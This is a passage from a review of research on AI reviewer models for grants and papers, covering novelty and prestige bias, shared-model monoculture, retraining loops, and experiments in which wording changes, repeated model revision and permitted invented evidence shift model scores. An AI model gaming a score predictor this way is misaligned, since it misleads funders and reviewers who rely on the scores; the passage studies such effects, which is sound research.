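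The study was observational, and its data did not include rejected first applications. The data also did not show whether an investigator had applied for renewal and lost or had never applied, and someone who changes topic may prefer to seek a new grant. Still, risky grants did worse on all four measures, even after controlling for the number and quality of the grant's publications, which makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to weaker results.

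### Journals that favour novel papers

Teplitskiy and colleagues found no bias against novelty at journals. Their data covered 20,538 manuscripts at two leading biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 at 47 physics journals. The average acceptance rate was 32 percent. Other things equal, journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. They also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. The papers that did best therefore combined a few surprising sources with many familiar ones.

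Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers' recommendations had little connection with novelty overall, though physics reviewers slightly favoured it. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, the acceptance rate was 7.0 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of papers than for the least novel fifth, and 18.1 points higher at *Cell*. *Cell*'s editors were also less likely to send highly conventional papers to reviewers.

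The study's main weakness is that many rejected papers are missing from it. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version of most manuscripts to measure their novelty, and they could not find one for 46 percent of the papers that *Cell* rejected. If very novel papers are more likely to be missing, the study would undercount the cases in which reviewers and editors rejected novel work. Novelty still predicted acceptance in the smaller group of *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscripts, which suggests that the missing papers do not fully explain the result.

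### Why proposals and papers may differ

Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty for unusual combinations of keywords, while Azoulay and Greenblatt found a reward using a similar measure. One difference is that researchers seeking grant renewal, like those submitting a finished paper, have results to show.

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), a theoretical paper by Gross and Bergstrom, explains why even unbiased reviewers could favor different research when judging proposals than when judging finished papers. They assume that scientists value research that changes what people believe. Suppose reviewers think hypothesis A has an 80 percent chance of being true and hypothesis B a 10 percent chance, and that a study of either one would settle whether it is true. Learning that B is true would move their beliefs by 90 points, while learning that A is true would move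 them by only 20. But reviewers think B is probably false, so averaged over both possible outcomes, they expect the study of A to move their beliefs by 32 points and the study of B by 18. They would fund the study of A, but they would rather publish a finished paper showing that B is true than one showing that A is true.

So reviewers could rationally be harder on novel proposals than on novel papers. B's low score is a mistake only if they underestimate its chance of success or the value of that success. For example, a project with a 20 percent chance of producing something worth 25 points, and otherwise nothing, is worth 5 points on average, more than a safe project worth 4. At a 10 percent chance, it is worth only 2.5 points, and the reviewers are right to prefer the safe one. Nobody can measure such chances well for a single proposal. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that novel proposals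 might really be worth less on average.

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that the penalty for risk is too large. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that pass should do better than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, riskier ones led to more citations in patents on all four measures, although for extreme outcomes the relationship reversed after they controlled for earlier productivity. The penalty was also larger for new investigators on most measures, and somewhat larger for more novel research. This evidence is suggestive, but patents are a narrow measure of value. The comparison also describes the average renewed grant, whereas the penalty matters most for grants near the cutoff. A few very successful risky projects could raise the average even if those near the cutoff deserved rejection.

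The evidence that grant reviewers avoid risk is stronger than the evidence that they avoid novelty. The evidence for a novelty penalty comes mostly from very novel proposals with no results yet, which are also the proposals a funder would most want a model to judge well. Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that few experiments on peer review can establish causes.

### Why novel work is hard for a trained predictor

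A predictor trained on scores like those in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment could learn to mark down very novel proposals, because doing so would make its predictions more accurate. It wouldn't need an explicit measure of novelty if something in the text tends to accompany novelty, such as an unfamiliar method or a lack of preliminary data.

The choice of training label could also matter. A predictor trained on reviewers' recommendations at the 49 journals would learn almost nothing of the editors' preference for novelty, while one trained on final decisions could learn some of it. If a journal replaced both reviewers and editors with the first predictor, novel papers could lose an advantage they now have, even though those reviewers had no bias against them.

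Novel work also gives a model few similar examples to learn from. If two keywords have never appeared together in the literature, they won't appear together in the training data. Predictions for unfamiliar work often move towards the average, so they aren't always too low. A model might also score the two halves of a new combination separately, give both decent scores, and miss the penalty that reviewers would have applied. Or it might learn from the many moderately novel proposals that novelty raises scores, and overrate the most novel ones. Finding out which of these happens requires testing the model.

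A model that reads only the submission can also check what others have already done only from memory. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* concludes that early review generators, including the trained model OpenReviewer, could not tell incremental from groundbreaking work without more context about the field. It reports that newer systems designed to assess novelty agree closely with human reviewers. Konan and colleagues warn that PaperScorer's output is not a measure of novelty or long-term impact. On ICLR 2025 papers, that output predicted later citations about as well as reviewers' scores did, with a correlation of about 0.25 for both, but the sample was small.

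### Prompted reviewers and disruptive papers

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of models prompted to review papers with later outcomes. It tested nine open-weight models on a collection of 28,033 papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS. When five of the models had only the title, abstract and keywords, the highest correlation with human scores was 0.15, and the correlation for Llama 3.3 70B was close to zero. Access to the full text made models more confident but not much more accurate.

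The models also scored papers too high. Akella and colleagues report inflation of 3 to 5 points out of 10, but their error tables suggest a lower average. The models' scores differed from human scores by 2.1 to 3.5 points on average, counting errors in both directions, and average inflation cannot exceed that. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans scored 3 or lower, compared with 1 point or less on papers that humans scored 7 or higher. This is roughly what would happen if a model gave almost everything an 8, and the models' average scores when given the full text were between 7.6 and 9.0. In a follow-up test, instructions about how rare high scores should be reduced one model's error from 1.9 points to 1.1, but did not make its judgments agree better with those of humans.

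For a smaller set of papers, Akella and colleagues compared scores with later citations and with measures of disruption and novelty. The table gives the correlations. In the rows for citations and disruption, the model column gives results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the other two rows, it gives the range for most models.

| Measure | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
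| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Novelty score | −0.10 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Conventionality score | −0.13 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Akella and colleagues emphasize that models' scores were more closely related to some later outcomes than to human scores. That is true of gpt-oss-120b and citations, but it may not mean that the model can recognize important work. The papers date from 2017 to 2023, so a model released in 2025 could have learned from its training data which of them became well known. The difference between the two correlations, 0.21 and 0.14, could also easily be chance. A follow-up test of gpt-oss-120b on the same set used 339 papers, and with a sample of that size each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05.

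The novelty row is hard to interpret because a lower *z*-score means a more novel paper in the original measure, and Akella and colleagues don't say whether they reversed it. If they did, the models slightly favoured novel papers and humans slightly disfavoured them; otherwise, the opposite is true. The second reading fits the row below better, because models would then have preferred conventional papers on both measures, and humans unconventional ones. The study therefore can't support the claim that models reward novelty more than reviewers do.

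The disruption result does not have this ambiguity. Both human reviewers and models gave lower scores to papers that turned out to be disruptive, and gpt-oss-120b did so more strongly. This is the most direct evidence that a reviewer model can be more conservative than human reviewers, though it comes from one field and a small set of papers. The models were not trained on review scores, so they did not learn this tendency by fitting reviewers' decisions. A model trained on those scores might show it more or less strongly.

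### Newer tests of how models judge novelty

Models can also label a new idea as old because they remember the paper that proposed it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked six current systems whether research ideas from ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions had already been studied as of the original submission deadline. The systems answered yes for 58 percent of the ideas to which reviewers had given the highest novelty grade, compared with 28 percent of those with the lowest. The systems had probably seen the papers in training, which would help explain the gap. In a separate check, they showed signs of recognizing 72 percent of the highest-graded ideas and 33 percent of the lowest-graded ones.

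The models did better when the researchers asked for a novelty grade instead, with a 68 percent chance of ranking an idea that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 above one graded 1 or 2. But recognizing the ideas could have helped the models here too, since the novel ideas were also more familiar to them. A predictor built on such a model might learn that familiar papers get high novelty scores. It would then work well on old papers but fail on new proposals, which the model cannot recognize however original they are.

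Authors may also be able to influence a model by describing their work as new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts from the UK's national research assessment that explicitly claimed novelty. This held in all four main subject groups, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. The wording may not have caused the higher scores, since the papers that claimed novelty may really have been more novel. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers were good at checking facts and covering the literature but struggled to assess new methods and theoretical contributions.

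A better test would use work that reviewers rejected and that later proved important, and a model whose training data ended before that importance became clear. No such test seems to exist yet, and the closest is *ReviewGuard* (2026), which aligned a reviewer model with long-term citations and tested it on the 1,000 most-cited papers among 5,567 accepted ones. The model was right 70 percent of the time about whether a paper belonged to the more cited half of this group, compared with 61 percent for human ratings. It rated papers 0.31 points higher than humans did on average, and 0.54 points higher in the most-cited tenth, so it raised ratings somewhat more for work that reviewers had undervalued. This suggests that developers can reduce some of reviewers' errors by training models on long-term citations. But reviewers had accepted all of these papers, so the result doesn't show that the model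 would have recognized important work that they rejected, and high citations don't show that a paper was novel.

### What is measured and what is inferred

Researchers have measured a penalty for very novel proposals in one grant competition, and have found that one prompted model's scores had a stronger negative correlation with disruption than human reviewers' scores did. They have not shown that a trained predictor reproduces or enlarges reviewers' penalty for novelty. Both claims are inferences from how training works. They are reasonable when reviewers penalize novelty and the text reveals that novelty, but the journal evidence shows that reviewers do not always penalize it.

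*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) bases a theoretical model on a related assumption, that an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer to a question and only some of those that disagree, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the AI is wrong and 80 percent of human researchers find the right answer. If the AI accepts fewer than one in four of the papers that contradict it, most accepted papers will repeat its mistake, even if no researcher used AI to write them. However, the acceptance rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real reviewer model.

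Researchers could use ICLR's public reviews to test whether models trained to predict review scores penalize novel papers more than reviewers do. They could calculate each submission's novelty from its references, then compare how reviewers' average scores and a model's predicted scores change as novelty rises, using only papers outside the training data. The comparison should use ranks, because predicted scores span a narrower range than reviewers' scores. If the most novel fifth of papers ranked lower with the model than with the reviewers, the model would have enlarged the penalty. Testing whether the reviewers' own ranking was fair would require a separate comparison with later results.

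## Bias by author, institution and topic, and how one shared model amplifies it

Reviewers may respond to who did the work, where the researchers are based and which people or places they study, as well as to the novelty of the work itself. Experiments can test for these responses more cleanly than for responses to novelty, because an experimenter can change the name on a paper without changing its content.

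### Famous and unknown authors

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by two of the team: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate who had 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute who had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 did. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

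The main comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have influenced who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised ratings of specific qualities, such as whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Inoua's disadvantage may be smaller in practice, because reviewers who knew from the invitation that the paper was his were more lenient than those who found out later. Among the reviewers who knew from the start, the gap between his version and the anonymous one was not statistically significant. The experiment used one paper and an extremely famous author, so it shows that prestige can have a very large effect but not how large the effect usually is.

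*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a conference experiment that covered more papers and more ordinary differences in prestige. Each submission had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If a paper had an even chance of a positive review, its chance would rise to 62, 61 or 68 percent, respectively. Reviewers also bid for papers, and those who saw names and affiliations favored papers from top institutions, so some of the effect may come from differences in which reviewers were assigned to which papers.

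Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts with different countries and universities attached, and found only weak evidence of bias. Other studies found more, perhaps because a famous person's name matters more than a university's, or because people behave differently when nothing depends on their ratings. In a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. Only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions were the same with and without names, though part of that difference was noise.

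Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding names can also make reviewers disagree more. One explanation is that a famous name influences all the reviewers in the same direction, which makes their scores more similar. Prestige bias would then make scores more consistent but less valid, and easier for a model to predict.

### Papers on languages other than English

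Real reviews of language technology papers include cases like Proposal D in the earlier example, the project on a language with few speakers. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) had experts label 529 review comments as biased or not, then used a language model to label 15,645 reviews from six venues. They counted criticism as biased only if it went beyond what the reviewed paper set out to do, as when one reviewer wanted a paper explicitly about Korean to test its method on Japanese as well.

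The model detected bias in 14.8 percent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4 percent for papers on English. Some of the biased comments were unearned praise. The rates for unfavourable comments alone were 10.5 and 0.35 percent. In about 62 percent of the unfavourable comments in the expert-labelled set, reviewers demanded that results extend to other languages when the paper had never claimed they did.

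The gap is so large that labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of it, though the kind of paper may explain some. Dataset papers drew more of these comments than papers on new methods, and papers on other languages may more often present datasets. The reviews also came mostly from accepted papers, so the study could miss cases where bias led to rejection. Its main limitation here is that it counted comments without measuring whether scores fell. A trained predictor would learn this bias only if the reviewers who made such comments also gave lower scores, which is likely but untested.

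### Changing only the name before a model scores the work

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) prompted nine language models to review 252 ICLR 2025 papers and changed only the details about the author. To vary the affiliation, they used eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. The table shows some of the results for papers the conference had accepted.

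| Model | Higher score with higher-ranked university | Higher score with lower-ranked university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, probability-weighted score | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |

The last row uses the probabilities behind the model's answer. If a model gives a 6 a probability of 0.7 and a 7 a probability of 0.3, it answers 6, but its probability-weighted score is 6.3. A better-known university might raise that to 6.35 without changing the answer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias. The percentages don't show its size, because even a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win. But small differences can matter to a funder that ranks many similar proposals. Some reviewer models, such as PaperScorer, also use probabilities as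 their scores.

A strong publication record had a larger effect than affiliation in many models. In roughly 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, a paper scored higher when its author was listed with 100 top-tier publications than with none, and the reverse was rare. Affiliation had a modest effect on decisions. One model, QwQ-32B, moved 21.4 percent of previously rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author was at a highly ranked university and 17.5 percent when the author was at a lower-ranked one, a difference of about four percentage points.

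*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found small effects with GPT-4o-mini, using ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and 402,500 responses. Quality scores were about 1 percent lower when the model acted as editor, and 0.6 percent lower when it acted as reviewer, if the author was from Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus, instead of Harvard or Stanford. Its recommendations to reject rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent. These effects are much smaller than the 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua, but the comparison is unfair because *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few were close to rejection, and the invented authors were not famous.

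Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation when testing two open-weight models on 165 ICLR 2026 papers. One of them, Pixtral-Large, gave an average score of 7.13 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.08 with an obscure one. However, the obscure institutions were fictitious, so the model could not have learned a bias against them. The test also had little room to find a bias, since Pixtral's average scores for clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers were within about 0.2 points of each other. A model this insensitive to quality may also be insensitive to affiliation.

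Some models show the opposite bias. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked models to act as a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured researchers from the Global South, especially from low-income countries, while two small open models favoured the Global North. In a pilot that presented one request at a time, every model approved every request. Although the models were not reviewing research, the results suggest that a preference can stay hidden until a model has to choose between people, as it would when funding is limited.

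All of these experiments tested prompted models, most of them well behind the best systems of late 2026. They show that a name can change the score a model gives, but the size and even the direction of the change vary between models. They provide little evidence about trained predictors, which also learn from how reviewers treated real authors.

### Why removing names is not enough

Hiding names and affiliations from a model is easier than hiding them from people, because a model receives only the text it is given. But the text can still reveal who wrote it. After Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly named the authors for six of them, because titles and authors had circulated earlier in preprints and news coverage. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts to prevent this. Tomkins and colleagues note that software predating modern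 language models could identify authors for 40 to 50 percent of anonymous papers, and for 80 percent when the author had at least 100 publications.

A model can also penalize an author without identifying anyone. Suppose half of all proposals come from prestigious universities, and reviewers who see the names give these an extra point. Of the prestigious proposals, 80 percent mention a large computing cluster, compared with 20 percent of the others. Developers then delete the names and train a model on the reviewers' scores. Proposals that mention a cluster received an average bonus of 0.8 points, because 80 percent of them come from prestigious universities, while the rest received an average of 0.2. The model learns to add 0.6 points for mentioning a cluster, even if clusters have nothing to do with merit.

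This shifts some of the bias instead of removing it. A researcher with a cluster at a little-known university now gains, and one without a cluster at a famous university loses. Famous universities still have an average advantage of 0.36 points, because the share of proposals that mention a cluster is 60 percentage points higher there and each mention adds 0.6 points. Writing style can act as a similar clue. Developers could avoid the problem by training only on scores from reviewers who never saw the names, but such scores are scarce because many funders ask reviewers to assess the team.

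Topic bias is even harder to remove than bias by author or institution, because a funder can't hide the topic from a model and still get a useful score. A reviewer cannot judge a study of Bengali, for example, without knowing that it is about Bengali.

### Inheriting a bias and amplifying it

A model inherits a bias if its scores show the same average gap between groups as the reviewers' scores. It amplifies the bias if the gap in scores or outcomes becomes larger than under the reviewers it replaced. To test for amplification, researchers would need people and a model to assess the same work under the same conditions. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers for comparison and acknowledge they can't say whether the model's prestige penalty is larger or smaller than people's.

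A model can reproduce a gap in scores exactly and still widen the gap in outcomes, because it applies the same penalty every time. Suppose a quarter of reviewers take two points off proposals from little-known universities and the rest are fair. With three randomly chosen reviewers, 42 percent of these proposals get no biased reviewer and lose nothing. A model that predicts the consensus score keeps the average penalty at half a point but applies it to every one of these proposals.

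As with the half-point novelty penalty, this matters most when proposals are close in merit. Suppose a small group of applicants loses half a point, although their proposals are as good as everyone else's. The funder sets a cutoff that 10 percent of the other applicants pass, and reviewers are as noisy as in the earlier example with two proposals. If merit varies as widely as the shared part of scores did at NeurIPS, the group's success rate is 4.9 percent with three reviewers and 4.2 percent with a noise-free model. If merit has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the rate is 2.6 percent with the reviewers and 0.2 percent with the model. A real model makes errors, some of which would happen to help members of the group, so the drop would usually be smaller. Nobody has measured this drop for a reviewer model in use.

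### Five funders and one model

Applicants who fail with one funder can try another. If five funders each reject a project with probability 0.8 and decide independently, all five reject it with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If they all use one model with the same cutoff, the probability is 80 percent, because all five make the same decision.

Scores from different human panels are correlated because the panels respond to the same merits and share some biases, while scores from different models are not perfectly correlated. In the sample of 60 ICLR papers described earlier, scores from individual human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14, which implies 0.33 between averages of three reviewers. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49. If scores are normally distributed, these figures give the following estimates.

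| How the five funders decide | Correlation between their scores | Chance that all five reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 33% |
| Three human reviewers each | 0.33 | 45% |
| A different model each | 0.49 | 51% |
| The same model | 1 | 80% |

By these rough numbers, replacing panels with five different models changes little, but replacing them all with one shared model changes a lot. Some of the agreement is justified, because weak projects should be rejected everywhere.

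Different models may become more alike, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. When more accurate models were wrong, they were more likely to share the same wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. The study also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had decided independently.

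Those figures should be treated with some caution. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that excess agreement depends on what one counts as normal, and that models can agree just because some questions are harder. Some wrong answers are also closer to correct than others. In the hiring simulation, every firm used the same job description, so some applicants were probably unsuitable for all of them. Still, a funder can't assume that a second company's model will catch the first one's mistakes. Predictors that different developers train on the same public ICLR reviews would probably also share many of the reviewers' biases.

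The strongest challenge to the five-funder example is that it holds each funder's cutoff fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that if the number of jobs stays the same, sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. In the example, projects average one grant each whether or not the funders share a model, but with a shared model, 20 percent of projects win all five grants and the rest win none. Funders rarely want to pay for the same project five times, so they would move down the list and fund others.

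This is a good reply to the claim that a shared model shuts more applicants out of funding altogether. It is less reassuring about triage, where a model with a fixed cutoff could keep a project from reaching a human reviewer at any of the five funders. It also leaves open which projects would miss out. Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can raise or lower the chance that a whole group misses out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. They also note that a single algorithm can be easier to check for discrimination than many separate ones, but this is true only if someone outside the funder can examine it.

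Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can also make the overall choice worse, even when the model is more accurate than each user's own judgment. Suppose two funders each support one of three proposals, with merits of 3, 2 and 1. One funder chooses first, and the other takes its favourite of the remaining two. Each funder's own reviewers rank the best proposal first 57 percent of the time, with independent errors. A shared model does so 60 percent of the time.

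Each funder does better with the model, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the best proposal goes unfunded 12.7 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent with separate reviewers, and the average total merit of the two funded projects falls from 4.48 to 4.47. These figures assume that each pair of proposals in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the reviewers and 0.46 for the model. Separate reviewers do better because the second funder independently evaluates a proposal that the first one overlooked.

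In this example the loss is tiny, and it disappears if the model ranks the best proposal first 62 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues' simulation is also consistent with this. Firms made their worst choices when they all used one randomly chosen model, and their best when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike.

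All of this work on shared models concerns hiring or test questions, and no study seems to have measured the effect among research funders. Most of it considers only a single round of decisions. Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that a shared algorithm tends to favour candidates about whom much is already known, so its users learn little about the others.

### When rejected work leaves no results

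A funder's records can make a biased model look good because rejected projects produce no results. Suppose a model approves 50 projects on English, of which 30 do well, and rejects 50 on smaller languages, of which 35 would have done well. The funder sees a success rate of 60 percent and has no reason to doubt the model. If the funder trains the next model on project results, the training data will contain no successful projects on smaller languages.

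Rejection also affects what the applicant does next. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt that compared early-career applicants for Dutch research grants whose review scores fell just above and just below the funding line. These applicants should be about equally good on average, so the grant probably caused any later gap between them. Over the following eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that research achievements made possible by the first grant explained the gap, so having won a grant seems to have been an advantage in itself.

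If a model learned from these careers that past grants predict high scores, its predictions would be accurate, but it would favor people for having once scored just above a funding cutoff. The study covers human decisions in one country, so applying it to reviewer models is an extrapolation. However, the mechanism requires only that a model have access to an applicant's record, and the experiment with 100 listed publications shows that prompted models do respond to such records.

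Topics can build up advantages in the same way, as in the earlier example of the language that stays poorly studied. *The present and future of peer review* points out that small differences also add up over several decisions. If one group has a 50 percent chance of passing each of four stages and another has a 45 percent chance, the second group is about a third less likely to pass all four.

Retraining can turn a model's own decisions into its training data. The applications that "la Caixa" removed in 2023 never got scores from its outside reviewers. If a funder leaves such cases out of the next training set, the new model sees fewer examples of the kind of work the old one rejected. Recording them as low scores would be worse. Suppose reviewers would put 30 percent of small-language proposals in the bottom class, but the model flags 40 percent and the funder records them all as bottom-class.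 A new model that reproduced these records exactly would also flag 40 percent. If it overshot by the same proportion as the first model, it would flag 53 percent. Retraining on a model's decisions therefore preserves its errors, but enlarges them only if each new model exaggerates the pattern in its training data. No published study seems to have followed a reviewer model through several rounds of retraining at a funder.

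The loop can run much faster inside an AI research system such as CycleResearcher, where the reviewer model's scores are used to train the model that writes the papers. If the reviewer model undervalues a topic, that topic could disappear from the generated papers within one training run.

A milder form of the loop may already have begun at conferences. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI-written text, that AI wrote about 21 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews in full. PaperScorer's training data includes papers from that year, so some of the decisions it learned from probably rest partly on other models' opinions. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, which found that scores in fully AI-written reviews were too tightly clustered to separate good papers from bad. A predictor trained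 on many such reviews would learn less about quality. It would also learn any bias the models share, with a smaller share of human reviews to offset it.

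## What happens when authors and AI systems aim for the predicted score

Researchers normally test reviewer models on papers that authors wrote for human reviewers. Once a funder or conference relies on a model, authors have a reason to write for the model instead. An AI research system trained on the model's scores will also learn to produce whatever scores well. The reviewer model may then predict human reviewers' scores badly, even though it hasn't changed.

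### Why a good predictor can stop predicting

A trained predictor can rely on surface features that do not make the work better. Konan and colleagues' simple model of ICLR decisions, for example, used paper length. Suppose half of all papers are good, and 70 percent of the good ones fill the page limit, compared with 30 percent of the others. A model that accepts every full-length paper and rejects the rest is right 70 percent of the time. If every author then fills the page limit, the model accepts everything and its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

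*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) relates this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Choosing among works without changing them causes a milder problem. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with merit, and both are normally distributed. If an AI research system generates 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the idea's merit will be only about 1.0 above. This is still better than choosing an idea at random, but the advantage can disappear if a few ideas get extremely high scores for reasons unrelated to merit, and a wide search is likely to find them.

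### Confident wording

*Style over Substance?* reports an October 2026 experiment on whether wording alone can change a model's decision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of which the conference had accepted, in two ways. One version stated the claims firmly, and the other was full of cautious phrases such as "appears" and "tends to". Claude was instructed to keep the scientific content the same in both. Six models then reviewed the versions separately. The paper treats a score above 4.5 out of 10 as acceptance.

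| Reviewer model | Average score, confident | Average score, cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

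The models' scores vary between runs, so some decisions would change even if the text stayed the same. The difference between the last two columns is therefore a better guide to the effect of changing the text than either column alone. It is 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 5 for Gemini, whose scores varied most between runs. Gemma's and Qwen's decisions rarely changed because both models scored nearly every paper well above the threshold. Sonnet's scores were also the closest to those of human reviewers, so close agreement on ordinary papers did not prevent changes to the text from changing its decisions.

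An author would probably gain less than these figures suggest. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, scored the confident versions significantly higher. The experiment mainly found a penalty for heavy hedging. Some of that penalty could be reasonable, since readers may expect less from a paper that hedges every claim. But a funder would not want to mark down applicants for being candid about uncertainty.

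### Repeated revision

An author can ask a model for a review, revise the paper and ask again. Hatzel and colleagues automated this for 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a review service for language-technology conferences. Qwen3.6-35B both reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds. When it could make only superficial edits, 36 percent of papers ended with a higher score and 22 percent with a lower one.

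Much of that movement was noise, since scores rose for 27 percent of unedited papers and fell for 28 percent when the model reviewed them again. Papers that the conference had rejected after human review gained more from the superficial edits, with scores rising for 42 percent and falling for 19 percent. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not raise scores further. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions made papers inconsistent, or that the model's safeguards kept it from fabricating much.

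*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found larger effects from a single rewrite of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Scores rose more often than they fell with all three reviewer models, even when a different model had rewritten the paper. The rewritten papers were also slightly more alike, with the average similarity of their abstracts and introductions rising from 0.497 to 0.529. Hatzel and colleagues object that the rewriting instructions may have encouraged substantial changes. They tested a version of the instructions without the parts likely to prompt such changes, though it did not forbid them, and found no clear effect on scores.

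A higher score after revision can also reflect a better paper. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for review criteria that predict citations, then had a model revise papers to score better on them without altering the results. Human experts preferred the revised version 79 percent of the time. Clearer writing helps readers, but if only some applicants revise this way, a funder could still rank a well-presented proposal above a better one.

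### Predictors that agree on papers but not on edits

Two predictors that rank papers similarly can still rank edits to those papers very differently. In November 2026, Yang and Wang tested this with two released text-only versions of PaperScorer (*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*). On 198 ICLR papers, the predictors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.60. A language model then rewrote single paragraphs to make them more convincing, and other models checked that the facts and the strength of the claims had stayed the same. Across 3,321 edits, the predictors' rankings of edits to the same paper had an average correlation of only 0.05.

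The edits also had little effect on the scores. An author who used one of the predictors to choose the best of five rewrites would gain an average of 1.3 to 1.8 points out of 100. Adding a single space to a paper changed its score about half as much as a typical rewrite did. Small-scale manipulation is therefore less of a worry, but the scores are also a poor guide to improving a paper. Near a cutoff, formatting that no reviewer would notice could decide the result.

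Yang and Wang also considered authors who have no access to the real predictor and use a substitute. Their substitute was a simple classifier whose ranking of the original papers correlated at 0.72 with one predictor's. The rewrites it chose did no better than rewrites chosen at random. So a substitute that ranks papers much as the predictor does may still be useless for choosing edits.

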